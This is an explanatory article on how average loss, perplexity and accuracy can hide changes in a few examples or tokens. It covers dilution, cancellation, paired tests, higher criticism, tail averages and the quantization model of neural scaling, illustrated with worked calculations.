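# Per-example and average loss: how a dataset mean can hide changes in a few points

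## Loss on one example and loss averaged over a dataset

In machine learning, a loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the correct answer. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero, and worse predictions have larger losses. A model has a loss on each example, but researchers usually report only the average over a dataset. This average is a good summary for many purposes, but it does not show how much each example contributed, and two models that behave quite differently can have the same average loss.

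### Loss on a single example

The usual loss for models that output probabilities is cross-entropy. When an input has one correct answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer. A textbook chapter, *Logistic Regression*, gives the example of a classifier that assigns a film review a probability of 0.70 of being positive and 0.30 of being negative. The loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36, if the review is positive, and −ln 0.30, or about 1.2, if it is negative. The loss is 0 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

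A language model does the same task with far more possible answers. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that the probabilities of the other tokens don't appear in the formula. In training, the model makes each prediction from the true preceding text rather than from its own earlier predictions, so a bad prediction doesn't change the context for the next one.

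Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the probabilities for scoring a whole sentence by hand. Their model is a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one word before it. They built it by counting word pairs in 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The sentence is "i want english food", and the end of the sentence counts as a fifth token. Taking the negative logarithm of each probability gives the token losses:

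| Token | Probability | Token loss |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| english | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The five losses add up to 10.39, and the word "english" alone accounts for about two-thirds of that.

### Average loss, perplexity and accuracy

The average loss over $N$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$ is

$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i.$$

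For language models, the items in the sum are usually tokens, so the restaurant query has an average token loss of 10.39/5, or 2.08. Perplexity, the exponential of the average token loss, is about 8 here. On average, the bigram model did about as well on this query as picking uniformly at random among eight words at each step.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it carries the same information on a stretched scale. Jurafsky and Martin trained several models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The bigram model had a perplexity of 170, and the trigram model, which looks at the two preceding words, had a perplexity of 109. These correspond to average token losses of 5.14 and 4.69.

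An average loss can improve while one of the predictions behind it gets worse. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy language with three words, red, blue and green, and a test text that reads "red red red red blue". Model A gives each word a probability of one third. Model B gives 0.8 to red and 0.1 to each of the others. Model A's perplexity is 3 and model B's is 1.89, so B is the better model of this text. B's loss on each "red" is 0.22, compared with 1.10 for A, but its loss on "blue" is 2.30, more than twice A's. The four improvements on "red" outweigh the worse prediction on "blue", and somebody who saw only the two perplexities would have no reason to suspect that any prediction had got worse.

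Token losses also show where a difference between two averages comes from. Replacing "english" with "chinese" in the restaurant query lowers the bigram model's total loss from 10.39 to 8.57. The swapped word accounts for 1.78 of that 1.82 drop, and "food" accounts for the rest. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) tests language models with comparisons like this. The method records perplexity after each token for two nearly identical prompts, then calculates what proportion of the difference comes from the few tokens that ought to matter.

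Accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, is also a mean, with each right answer scored 1 and each wrong answer 0. A well-known example is accuracy on MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 fields from medicine to law. Accuracy ignores confidence. On a two-way question, a right answer given probability 0.51 counts the same as one given 0.99, though the losses are 0.67 and 0.01. A single question can change accuracy on a set of N questions by at most 1/N, whereas the loss on one example has no upper limit. If a model gives probability zero to even one token of the test text, the total loss is infinite and perplexity is undefined. Designers of n-gram models reserve a little probability for unseen word sequences partly for this reason.

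Jurafsky and Martin write that an improvement in perplexity usually goes along with better performance on tasks such as translation or speech recognition, but does not guarantee it. They recommend confirming the gain on the real task where possible.

### Why the mean is the standard summary

People usually test a model to learn how well it will do on questions it hasn't seen. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The mean score on the test then estimates the expected score over that population, which is the quantity of interest. By the law of large numbers, this estimate converges to the expected score as the number of questions grows. The same reasoning applies to loss, provided the losses have a finite variance.

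The noise in the mean is also easy to estimate. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. If a model answers 65.5% of questions correctly, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points on a test of 164 questions, the size of the coding test HumanEval, and about 0.7 points on a test of 5,000. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a little over a hundred questions are enough for the usual confidence intervals to apply.

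This holds only if the questions are independent draws, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. That is about three times as large, and equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent questions. Tokens from the same document are presumably correlated too, in which case a million tokens from a hundred documents give a much less precise average than a million independent tokens would.

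Sampling also adds noise within each question, because a language model may answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. For multiple-choice tests, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct option as the score instead of grading a sampled answer, which removes this noise. In an example where the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, this change cuts the variance of the mean by two-thirds.

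Developers also use the mean because training is designed to lower it. The usual method, gradient descent, computes the average loss over a batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce it. Developers can therefore watch the average to see whether training is working.

### Training loss and held-out loss

The average loss on the training data makes a model look better than it is. Training selects weights that do well on those particular examples, so the training loss is a poor guide to how the model will do on others. Jurafsky and Martin give the extreme case of a model that captures its training data perfectly, and so has an excellent training loss, but performs terribly on everything else.

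Held-out data are examples that developers keep out of training, and held-out loss is the average loss on them. Because the weights were not trained on these examples, held-out loss gives an unbiased estimate of performance on new data of the same kind. Developers commonly hold out two sets. They check the development set as often as they like while making changes, and run the test set only once or a very few times at the end. A developer who checks the test set repeatedly will tend to keep changes that happen to improve results on that set, even without training on it.

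The estimate fails when test examples leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. Language models train on web text, and MMLU is on the web, so a model may well have trained on some of its questions. Accuracy then overstates what the model can do. The leak may affect only some questions, and average accuracy combines those with the rest.

### Averaging over tokens and averaging over documents

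The average loss on a dataset is ambiguous unless the unit being averaged, such as tokens or documents, is specified. Suppose a dataset consists of a 900-token report and a 100-token letter, and a model's mean token loss is 2.0 on the report and 4.0 on the letter. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives 2.2, while averaging the two documents' means gives 3.0. The corresponding perplexities are about 9 and 20.

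UK AISI's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the Inspect evaluation software, describes one metric that weights each sample by its number of tokens and another that weights all samples equally. The choice matters most when a change happens in a short document. If a later version of the model lowers the letter's loss from 4.0 to 1.0 and leaves the report's loss unchanged, the token average falls by 0.3 and the document average by 1.5.

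Token weighting matches language model training, where the loss is a mean over the tokens in a batch. Document weighting makes more sense when each document represents one person or case and a long document should not count more than a short one.

Even when every token has equal weight, an average can combine tokens that are better examined separately. *MesaNet* (2025), which compares language model designs, points out that perplexity gives the same weight to a token near the start of a text, where the model has little context, as to one thousands of tokens in. The aggregate may therefore mask differences between two designs that occur early or late in a text. The paper instead averages separately at each position, over all texts long enough to reach it.

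The average loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One model's tokenizer may keep "Word" whole while another's splits it into "Wo" and "rd". The second piece is easy to guess after the first. If the loss is 4.0 on the whole word, and 3.6 and 0.4 on the two pieces, the total is the same but the average per token is 4.0 in one case and 2.0 in the other. *Ask a Local* (2025), a paper on detecting false statements by comparing several models' perplexities, avoids this bias by keeping only the highest value among the pieces of each word.

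Comparisons across tokenizers often use bits per byte instead, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. The number of bytes doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) examines another measure, which takes a model's loss per token and subtracts the loss of a baseline based only on how common each token is. The subtraction was meant to make results comparable across vocabularies, but the result still depends on the number of bytes per token, as loss per token does.

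### Equal means from different losses

Here are the losses of one model on two datasets of five yes-or-no questions each.

| Question | Loss in dataset A | Loss in dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| **Mean** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

The model has the same average loss on datasets A and B. In dataset A, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.37 on all five questions, so it gets them all wrong if it picks the more probable option. In dataset B, it gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.90 on four questions and 0.01 on the fifth, so it gets four right and puts almost all of its probability on the wrong answer to the fifth.

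Reporting more summary numbers helps somewhat. Accuracy is 0% for A and 80% for B, and the standard error is zero for A and 0.9 for B, so either number distinguishes the two datasets. But suppose that in a new version of the model, the loss on question 1 of dataset B rises from 0.1 to 4.6 and the loss on question 5 falls from 4.6 to 0.1. The mean, standard error and accuracy do not change, so only the individual losses show that a user who relied on question 1 now gets a confident wrong answer.

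A mean may hide memorization and local failure. In memorization, a model stores details of individual training examples, such as one person's name and phone number, and somebody can later extract them. The held-out average includes none of those examples, and the training average includes them among a great many others. In local failure, a model with a good average does badly on a few inputs or on one group of people, which is why some fairness evaluations look at the worst-off group instead of the mean.

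## How an average dilutes a change in a few examples

Suppose a developer retrains a model, and the new version's loss is much lower on a handful of examples and about the same on all the others. The average loss also falls, but usually by too little to notice. The size of the drop depends on how many examples changed, how much each one changed and the size of the dataset.

### The change in the mean

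Write $d_i$ for the new loss on example $i$ minus the old loss. The change in the mean is the mean of the changes:

$$\bar{L}_{\text{new}} - \bar{L}_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i.$$

If $k$ of the $N$ examples each change by $\delta$ and the rest don't change, the sum has $k$ terms equal to $\delta$ and $N-k$ terms equal to zero. The mean therefore changes by

$$\frac{k}{N}\,\delta.$$

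The factor $k/N$ dilutes the change. Suppose that in a dataset of a million examples, the loss on each of ten examples falls from 3.0 to 0.1 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The probability of the correct answer on each rises from 5% to 90%. These changes lower the mean loss by 10 × 2.9 / 1,000,000, or 0.000029 nats.

For a dataset of a given size, the change in the mean depends only on the product $k\delta$. In a dataset of a million examples, if the loss on each of 29,000 examples fell by 0.001 nats, the mean would fall by the same 0.000029 nats, although no user could tell the difference on any of them. For a single example to move the mean by 0.01 nats, its loss would have to change by 10,000 nats.

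### Cancellation

When two questions in dataset B swapped losses, the mean stayed the same because one loss fell by as much as the other rose. This is cancellation, a separate problem from dilution, and it can hide changes on most of a dataset. If 300,000 examples in a million improve by 0.5 nats, another 300,000 get worse by 0.5, and the rest stay the same, the mean doesn't change.

The two effects separate if we write the size of the change in the mean as a product:

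$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum d_i\right| = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum |d_i|\right) \times C, \qquad C = \frac{\left|\sum d_i\right|}{\sum |d_i|}.$$

The term in brackets is the average absolute change. $C$ is 1 when all the changes have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. With 600,000 changed examples, the average absolute change is 0.3 and $C$ is 0. With ten, it is 0.000029 and $C$ is 1. Averaging the absolute changes therefore prevents cancellation, but changes in a few examples are still diluted.

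Cancellation is common in training. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss fell notably on only 26% of the tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on the remaining 12%, or roughly 38,000 tokens.

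Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, think cancellation also explains why the average loss abruptly starts to fall more slowly early in training. In what they call zero-sum learning, the weight changes that would help different examples become systematically opposed, so a training step that lowers the loss on some examples raises it on others. On this account, the model can still be changing when the loss curve flattens.

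Some apparent cancellation is only noise, however. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) compared sizes of BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the large version did worse than the base version on 4.5% of the items and better on 7%, for a net gain of 2.5 points. But two base models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning disagreed on 8% of the items, while their accuracies differed by 0.1 points. To interpret changes in results on individual examples, a developer has to know how much those results vary by chance.

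### Ten examples in a million

The same question arises for the mean. Suppose that the losses in the million-example dataset have a standard deviation of 1.0. If the developer scores the old and new models on separate samples of a million examples, each mean has a standard error of $1.0/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.001. For the difference between two independent means, Miller gives

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2},$$

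which is about 0.0014 here. The shift of 0.000029 is 0.02 standard errors, far too small to detect.

Most of that noise comes from the choice of examples, since one sample may be harder than the other. Scoring both models on the same examples largely removes this noise, because an example's difficulty affects both losses and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The standard error of the paired comparison is the standard deviation of the differences $d_i$, divided by $\sqrt{N}$. If the differences on unchanged examples have a standard deviation of 0.1, the paired standard error is 0.0001 and the shift is 0.29 standard errors. Pairing makes the test 14 times as sensitive, but the shift is still well below the two standard errors that people usually require.

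The ten examples are easy to spot individually. Each has changed by 2.9, which is 29 times the usual standard deviation of 0.1. About 69 examples would have to change this much to move the paired mean by two standard errors, or about 975 with separate samples.

In general, let $s$ be the standard deviation of the difference noise. The mean shifts by $k\delta/N$ and its standard error is $s/\sqrt{N}$, so the two tests have these signals, measured in units of their own noise:

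$$\text{mean test: } \frac{k\delta}{s\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{single-example test: } \frac{\delta}{s}.$$

The ratio between them is $k/\sqrt{N}$. In a dataset of a million examples, the mean gives the larger signal once more than 1,000 of them change. The table shows several patterns of change with $s = 0.1$.

| Changed examples | Change in each (nats) | Shift in the mean | Signal in the mean | Signal in each changed example |
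|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.000029 | 0.29 | 29 |
| 69 | 2.9 | 0.0002 | 2 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 2 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

In the last row, every example improves by a thousandth of a nat. This change is too small to detect in individual examples, but it moves the mean by ten standard errors. If the noise is normal and every example changes by the same amount, no test is more powerful than one based on the mean. A broad improvement from longer training or a larger model is probably closer to this case than to the first row, so the mean is a sensible way to detect it.

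The first row depends heavily on the assumption that $s$ is 0.1. Miller's formula for the paired standard error in terms of the correlation between the two models' scores is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\text{Corr}(A,B)}.$$

If each model's losses have a standard deviation of 1.0, $s = 0.1$ implies a correlation of 0.995. That may be reasonable for two nearby checkpoints of one model, but it is much too high for most pairs of models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found, across more than 100,000 pairs, that the variance of the paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Those were mostly right-or-wrong scores, so the figure may not apply to loss, but if it did, $s$ would be 1.0. Each of the ten examples would then be only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean,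 and around 1,900 unchanged examples would be at least that far from it in the same direction by chance.

Developers can reduce $s$ by averaging over several answers or runs. On the coding test HumanEval, the same paper calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 2 to 4. Lower noise strengthens the mean test and the single-example test by the same factor, so the ratio $k/\sqrt{N}$ stays the same.

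A developer can find $s$ by comparing two runs that should be equivalent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind on two samples from the same model. The paper also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a shift reported as two standard errors is really between 0.8 and 1.2 standard errors.

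### Testing every example

Testing a million examples one by one produces many false alarms. With normally distributed noise, about 45,500 of them will lie more than two standard deviations from zero even if nothing has changed. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among a million tests at 5%, each test can have a false-alarm chance of only 0.00000005. This puts the threshold at about 5.5 standard deviations, or 0.55 nats if $s$ is 0.1. The ten examples at 29 standard deviations are far above it.

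This threshold rises slowly with the size of the dataset. It is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is 3.7 for a thousand examples, 5.3 for a million and 6.4 for a billion. Between a thousand and a billion examples, the signal-to-noise ratio in the mean for a fixed group of changed examples falls by a factor of 1,000. A big change in individual losses is therefore almost as easy to find in a larger dataset, provided that someone has stored those losses. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), for example, released a loss matrix covering a million tokens through training.

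Geneticists have the same problem when they look for the few places in the genome that affect a trait. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) describes scans of 300,000 to 1,000,000 positions. The standard approach is to test each position and adjust the threshold for the number of tests.

The threshold of 5.5 assumes independent, normal noise of the same size on every example, and losses may well violate all three conditions. Lin and colleagues found that the losses of many tokens kept fluctuating throughout training, including tokens they classed as consistently low or high. If the loss on some token normally varies by 1.0 between checkpoints, a change of 2.9 isn't remarkable. A careful test needs a noise estimate for each example, which takes repeated runs. Zhong and colleagues trained 50 models of each size, using ten pretraining seeds and five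 fine-tuning runs per seed.

They used these runs to estimate how many items the large BERT gets wrong more often than the smallest version, BERT-Mini. For each item, they calculated the share of runs that answered correctly at each size. They then built a baseline by mixing the runs into two groups, each half large and half small, so that any difference between the groups was noise. From BERT-Mini to the large BERT, the share of correct runs fell by at least 40 percentage points on 4.22% of items, compared with 0.35% in the baseline. Subtracting the two implies that the larger model is worse on at least about 3.9% of items, although its overall accuracy is 10 points higher.

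A more standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. On the same comparison, it gave a lower bound of only 1.9%, but it identifies particular items, whereas the subtraction only estimates how many there are.

### Rare and weak changes

Comparing the number of results past a cutoff with the number that noise would produce can work even when no single result is convincing. The statistician John Tukey taught a version of this idea in 1976 and called it higher criticism. In his story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 that are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed a score for the whole body of tests:

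$$HC_\alpha = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,(\text{share significant at level } \alpha - \alpha)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

For the psychologist's tests the score is −0.43, and Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would be evidence of something real.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the method by calculating the score at every level up to some limit and taking the largest. This avoids guessing the right cutoff in advance. They studied $N$ results that are normal noise, except for a small fraction whose mean is shifted by $\mu$ standard deviations. To see what happens as $N$ grows, they set the fraction to $N^{-\beta}$ and the shift to $\mu = \sqrt{2r\ln N}$. A larger $\beta$ makes the shifted results rarer, and a larger $r$ makes the shift larger.

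The difficult cases have $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1 and $r$ below 1. The number of shifted results is $N^{1-\beta}$, so the signal in the mean is $N^{1/2-\beta}\mu$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. The shifted results are also typically smaller than the largest values that noise produces, so they don't stand out individually. Yuri Ingster had worked out exactly when detection is still possible. The boundary is

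$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4}, \\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

For large enough $N$, the best test makes almost no errors if $r$ is above $\rho^*(\beta)$, and no test does better than guessing if $r$ is below it. The best test normally requires $\beta$ and $r$, which are unknown in practice. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without using either value.

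Testing only the largest result works as well as higher criticism when $\beta$ is at least 3/4, which means about 32 or fewer changed examples in a million. Between 32 and 1,000 changed examples, both this test and the false discovery rate procedure need stronger changes than higher criticism does. Fisher's method, which combines tests by adding the logarithms of their p-values, fails throughout the difficult range. Like the mean, it sums over all $N$ results, so the few changed ones have little effect on it.

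In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), Donoho and Jin simulated a million results and shifted about 1,000 of them by two standard deviations. The higher criticism scores were well separated from those for pure noise. The shift would move the mean by only two standard errors, so a test with a threshold of two would miss the change about half the time. A Bonferroni threshold of 5.5 would catch a shifted result in about one run in five. Higher criticism gets its extra power from the excess of large results. Noise alone puts about 32 results beyond four standard deviations, and the shifted group adds about 23 more, which is around four times the usual variation in the count.

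The cutoff in this calculation is twice the size of the shift, which their earlier paper shows is the best place to look when changes are weak. Shifted results are most common near two standard deviations, but noise is so common there that the extra results make little difference. Further out, noise and shifted results are both rarer, but shifted results make up a larger share.

These results are about very large $N$, so a change that is detectable in theory may not be detectable in any dataset a developer is likely to have. Donoho and Jin calculate one case just above the boundary, with $\sqrt{N}$ shifted results and $r = 0.05$. For a million results, the expected signal is 1.6 and the threshold is about 2.3. For ten billion, the signal rises to 2.3, which is still below the threshold of 2.5.

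Another option is to add up the squares of the differences, which prevents cancellation and gives large changes more weight. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that this kind of test, the basis of the analysis of variance, is close to optimal when at least about $\sqrt{N}$ results are shifted, but it is poor at detecting a single large change. In a million results, a lone change must be on the order of $N^{1/4}$, or 32 standard deviations, for this test to detect it, whereas a test of the largest result can detect a change of about 5.3 standard deviations.

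The sum of squares detects ten changes of 29 standard deviations each, because they add 8,410 to a total that normally varies by about 1,400. But that total is around a million, so underestimating the noise's standard deviation by 0.4% would raise the total by about the same amount even if no examples had changed.

### What a low mean rules out

A mean does put a limit on how many examples can have a high loss. Cross-entropy is never negative, so low losses elsewhere can't offset a high one by going below zero. If a share $p$ of the examples have losses above $t$, they alone contribute at least $pt$ to the mean. Therefore

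$$p \le \frac{\bar{L}}{t}.$$

By Markov's inequality, if the mean loss is 0.01, at most 0.2% of the examples can have a loss above 5. In a dataset of a million examples, that allows up to 2,000 on which the model gives the correct answer a probability below 0.7%. The mean would have to be below 0.000005 to guarantee that no example has a loss above 5.

The bound is weaker still for ordinary language modelling, where an average token loss of 2 implies only that at most 40% of the tokens have losses above 5. Reporting the standard deviation as well can tighten the bound considerably. If the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a version of Chebyshev's inequality lowers the limit from 2,000 examples in a million to about 400.

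None of this applies to the change in the mean between two models, because the differences can be negative and cancel.

### Maximum, quantiles and tail averages

Instead of the mean, a developer could report a statistic about the highest losses. The maximum is the loss on the worst example. A high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, is a value that 1% of the losses exceed, but it doesn't depend on how far they exceed it. A tail average is the mean loss over the worst examples, such as the worst 1%.

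A tail average, which covers only the examples with the highest loss, dilutes a change in those examples less than the overall mean does. The worst 1% of a million examples is 10,000 examples. If ten of these get worse by 2.9 nats each, the tail average rises by 0.0029 nats, a hundred times as much as the overall mean. The 99th percentile doesn't change, because the ten examples were already above it. Averaging over a known subgroup reduces dilution in a similar way, but the developer has to know which subgroup to look at.

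However, a tail average, the mean of only the highest losses, can stay the same when a few examples improve. In the main example, ten losses fell from 3.0 to 0.1. If the losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1.0, the worst 1% are those above 4.6. The ten losses were below 4.6 even before they fell, so the tail average doesn't change. This matters for memorization, where the loss on a training example becomes unusually low.

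Looking at the tail of the differences $d_i$ instead of their mean reveals the changed examples. With $s = 0.1$, the largest difference that noise produces among a million examples is about 0.5 nats, so the ten differences of −2.9 nats are the largest in magnitude.

Developers can also train a model on a tail average. Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, use the mean of the $K$ largest losses in the training set. (They write $k$, but here $k$ is the number of changed examples.) With $K = N$ this is the ordinary average, and with $K = 1$ it is the maximum. Sorting all the losses at every training step would be awkward, so they use an equivalent form:

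$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L_{[i]} = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{\lambda + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(L_i - \lambda,\, 0)\right\},$$

where $L_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest loss. The best $\lambda$ is the $K$-th largest loss. Examples with losses below $\lambda$ contribute nothing to the sum, so training makes no effort to improve them further. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ along with the model's weights.

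They tested this on eight classification datasets with simple linear models, choosing $K$ on held-out data and averaging over ten random splits. These are some of the test error rates with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy:

| Dataset | Maximum loss | Average loss | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 22.4% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| Australian | 19.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| German | 28.2% | 25.4% | 23.3% |
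| Spambase | 21.3% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Training on the tail average was at least as good as training on the ordinary average for all eight datasets. This result is modest, because the search over $K$ included $K = N$, which is the ordinary average, and several of the gains were around one percentage point or less. Still, focusing on the worst examples in training sometimes improved the average error on new ones. These experiments don't test whether this carries over from small linear models to large neural networks.

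### Outliers and wrong labels

The main objection to tail measures is that the worst examples in a dataset are often bad data. If somebody has labelled a cat picture as a dog, a good model will have a high loss on it, and a better model may have an even higher one. The maximum loss is especially vulnerable, since one wrong label can determine it. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, training on the maximum did worse than training on the average for every dataset.

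They also derive a limit on how small the tail can be. When the inputs don't fully determine the labels, even the best possible classifier makes some errors, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. For the tail average to lead to the best classifier in the limit of unlimited data, the tail's share of the examples, $K/N$, must generally be at least the Bayes error. With hinge loss, another common loss for classifiers, a share above twice the Bayes error is enough. Suppose a random 5% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong and the task is otherwise perfectly predictable. Training on the worst 1% of examples would mostly mean training on wrong labels. The tail must contain at least 5% of the examples, and with hinge loss more than 10% is enough.

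The same problem affects the search for examples that got worse. Zhong and colleagues read the items that BERT-Mini almost always got right and the large BERT almost always got wrong. These had more wrong or debatable labels than usual, so the larger model probably gave the better answer on some of them. But others had correct labels, and on those it really was worse. The losses alone can't separate the two kinds, so someone has to read the examples. Reading ten flagged examples takes a few minutes, but the worst 1% of a million is 10,000 examples.

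## Sudden changes on single tokens under a smooth training curve

The average loss can also hide changes within a single training run. It usually falls smoothly, which could result from gradual improvement on every token or from many sudden improvements on individual tokens at different times.

### How abrupt drops add up

Suppose a developer tracks 1,000 tokens through training. The loss on each token is 5.0 until the model learns it and 1.0 afterwards. The model learns easy tokens before hard ones, and the number of unlearned tokens halves each time the number of training steps quadruples.

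| Training step | Tokens not yet learned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 3.0 |
| 16,000 | 250 | 2.0 |
| 64,000 | 125 | 1.5 |

When the model learns one token, that token's loss drops by 4.0, but the average over 1,000 tokens drops by only 0.004, so the curve looks smooth. But no token ever has a loss of 3.0 or 2.0. The part of the average above 1.0 follows a power law: it is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −1/2. The average losses of real language models also follow power laws in training steps, data and model size. Developers use these power laws, called scaling laws, to decide how large a model to train and on how much text.

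The curve is smooth only because the drops come at different times. If 300 of the tokens depended on one skill and the model suddenly learned it, the average would fall by 1.2 at once.

The average would follow the same path if the loss on every token fell gradually from 5.0 to 1.5. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the losses on single tokens.

### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that what a network learns comes in discrete pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered sequence, and a network either has it or lacks it. The paper also assumes that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that how often each quantum is needed for prediction follows a power law.

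Let the $k$-th quantum matter for a share $p_k = k^{-(\alpha+1)}/\zeta(\alpha+1)$ of the tokens, where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If the loss on those tokens is $b$ before the network learns the quantum and $a$ afterwards, a network with the first $n$ quanta has an average loss of about

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

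If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the average loss is also a power law in model size, with the same exponent $\alpha$. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open language models. On this account, with an exponent that small, halving the part of the loss above $a$ would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

One experiment tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to predict whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. These drops happened at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly.

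Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured this smoothing in a network trained on 64 similar subtasks. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median fall on a single subtask. The network generally learned the more common subtasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) derives the loss curve of a simple network learning a target function with many components. The loss from each component stays nearly constant for a long time and then drops sharply. If the strength of the $p$-th component is $p^{-\beta}$, the network learns it after a time proportional to $p^{\beta}$, and the drops add up to a power law in the total loss.

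But we can't infer much about the order or speed of learning from a smooth average. Michaud and colleagues assume that the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, which gives an exponent of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ for training steps. In the alternative Domino model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the number of skills a network has learned grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the exponent for steps is $\alpha$, the same as for model size. The paper describes this as closer to published scaling laws, but doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes them.

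### Tokens that depend on several skills

The pattern is less clear in real text than in the artificial tasks. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The loss dropped sharply at one model size on a few tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes.

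"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" borrows terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. If a token needs both grammar and a particular fact, its loss may fall once when the model learns the grammar and again when it learns the fact. With enough quanta, the token's loss curve would look smooth too.

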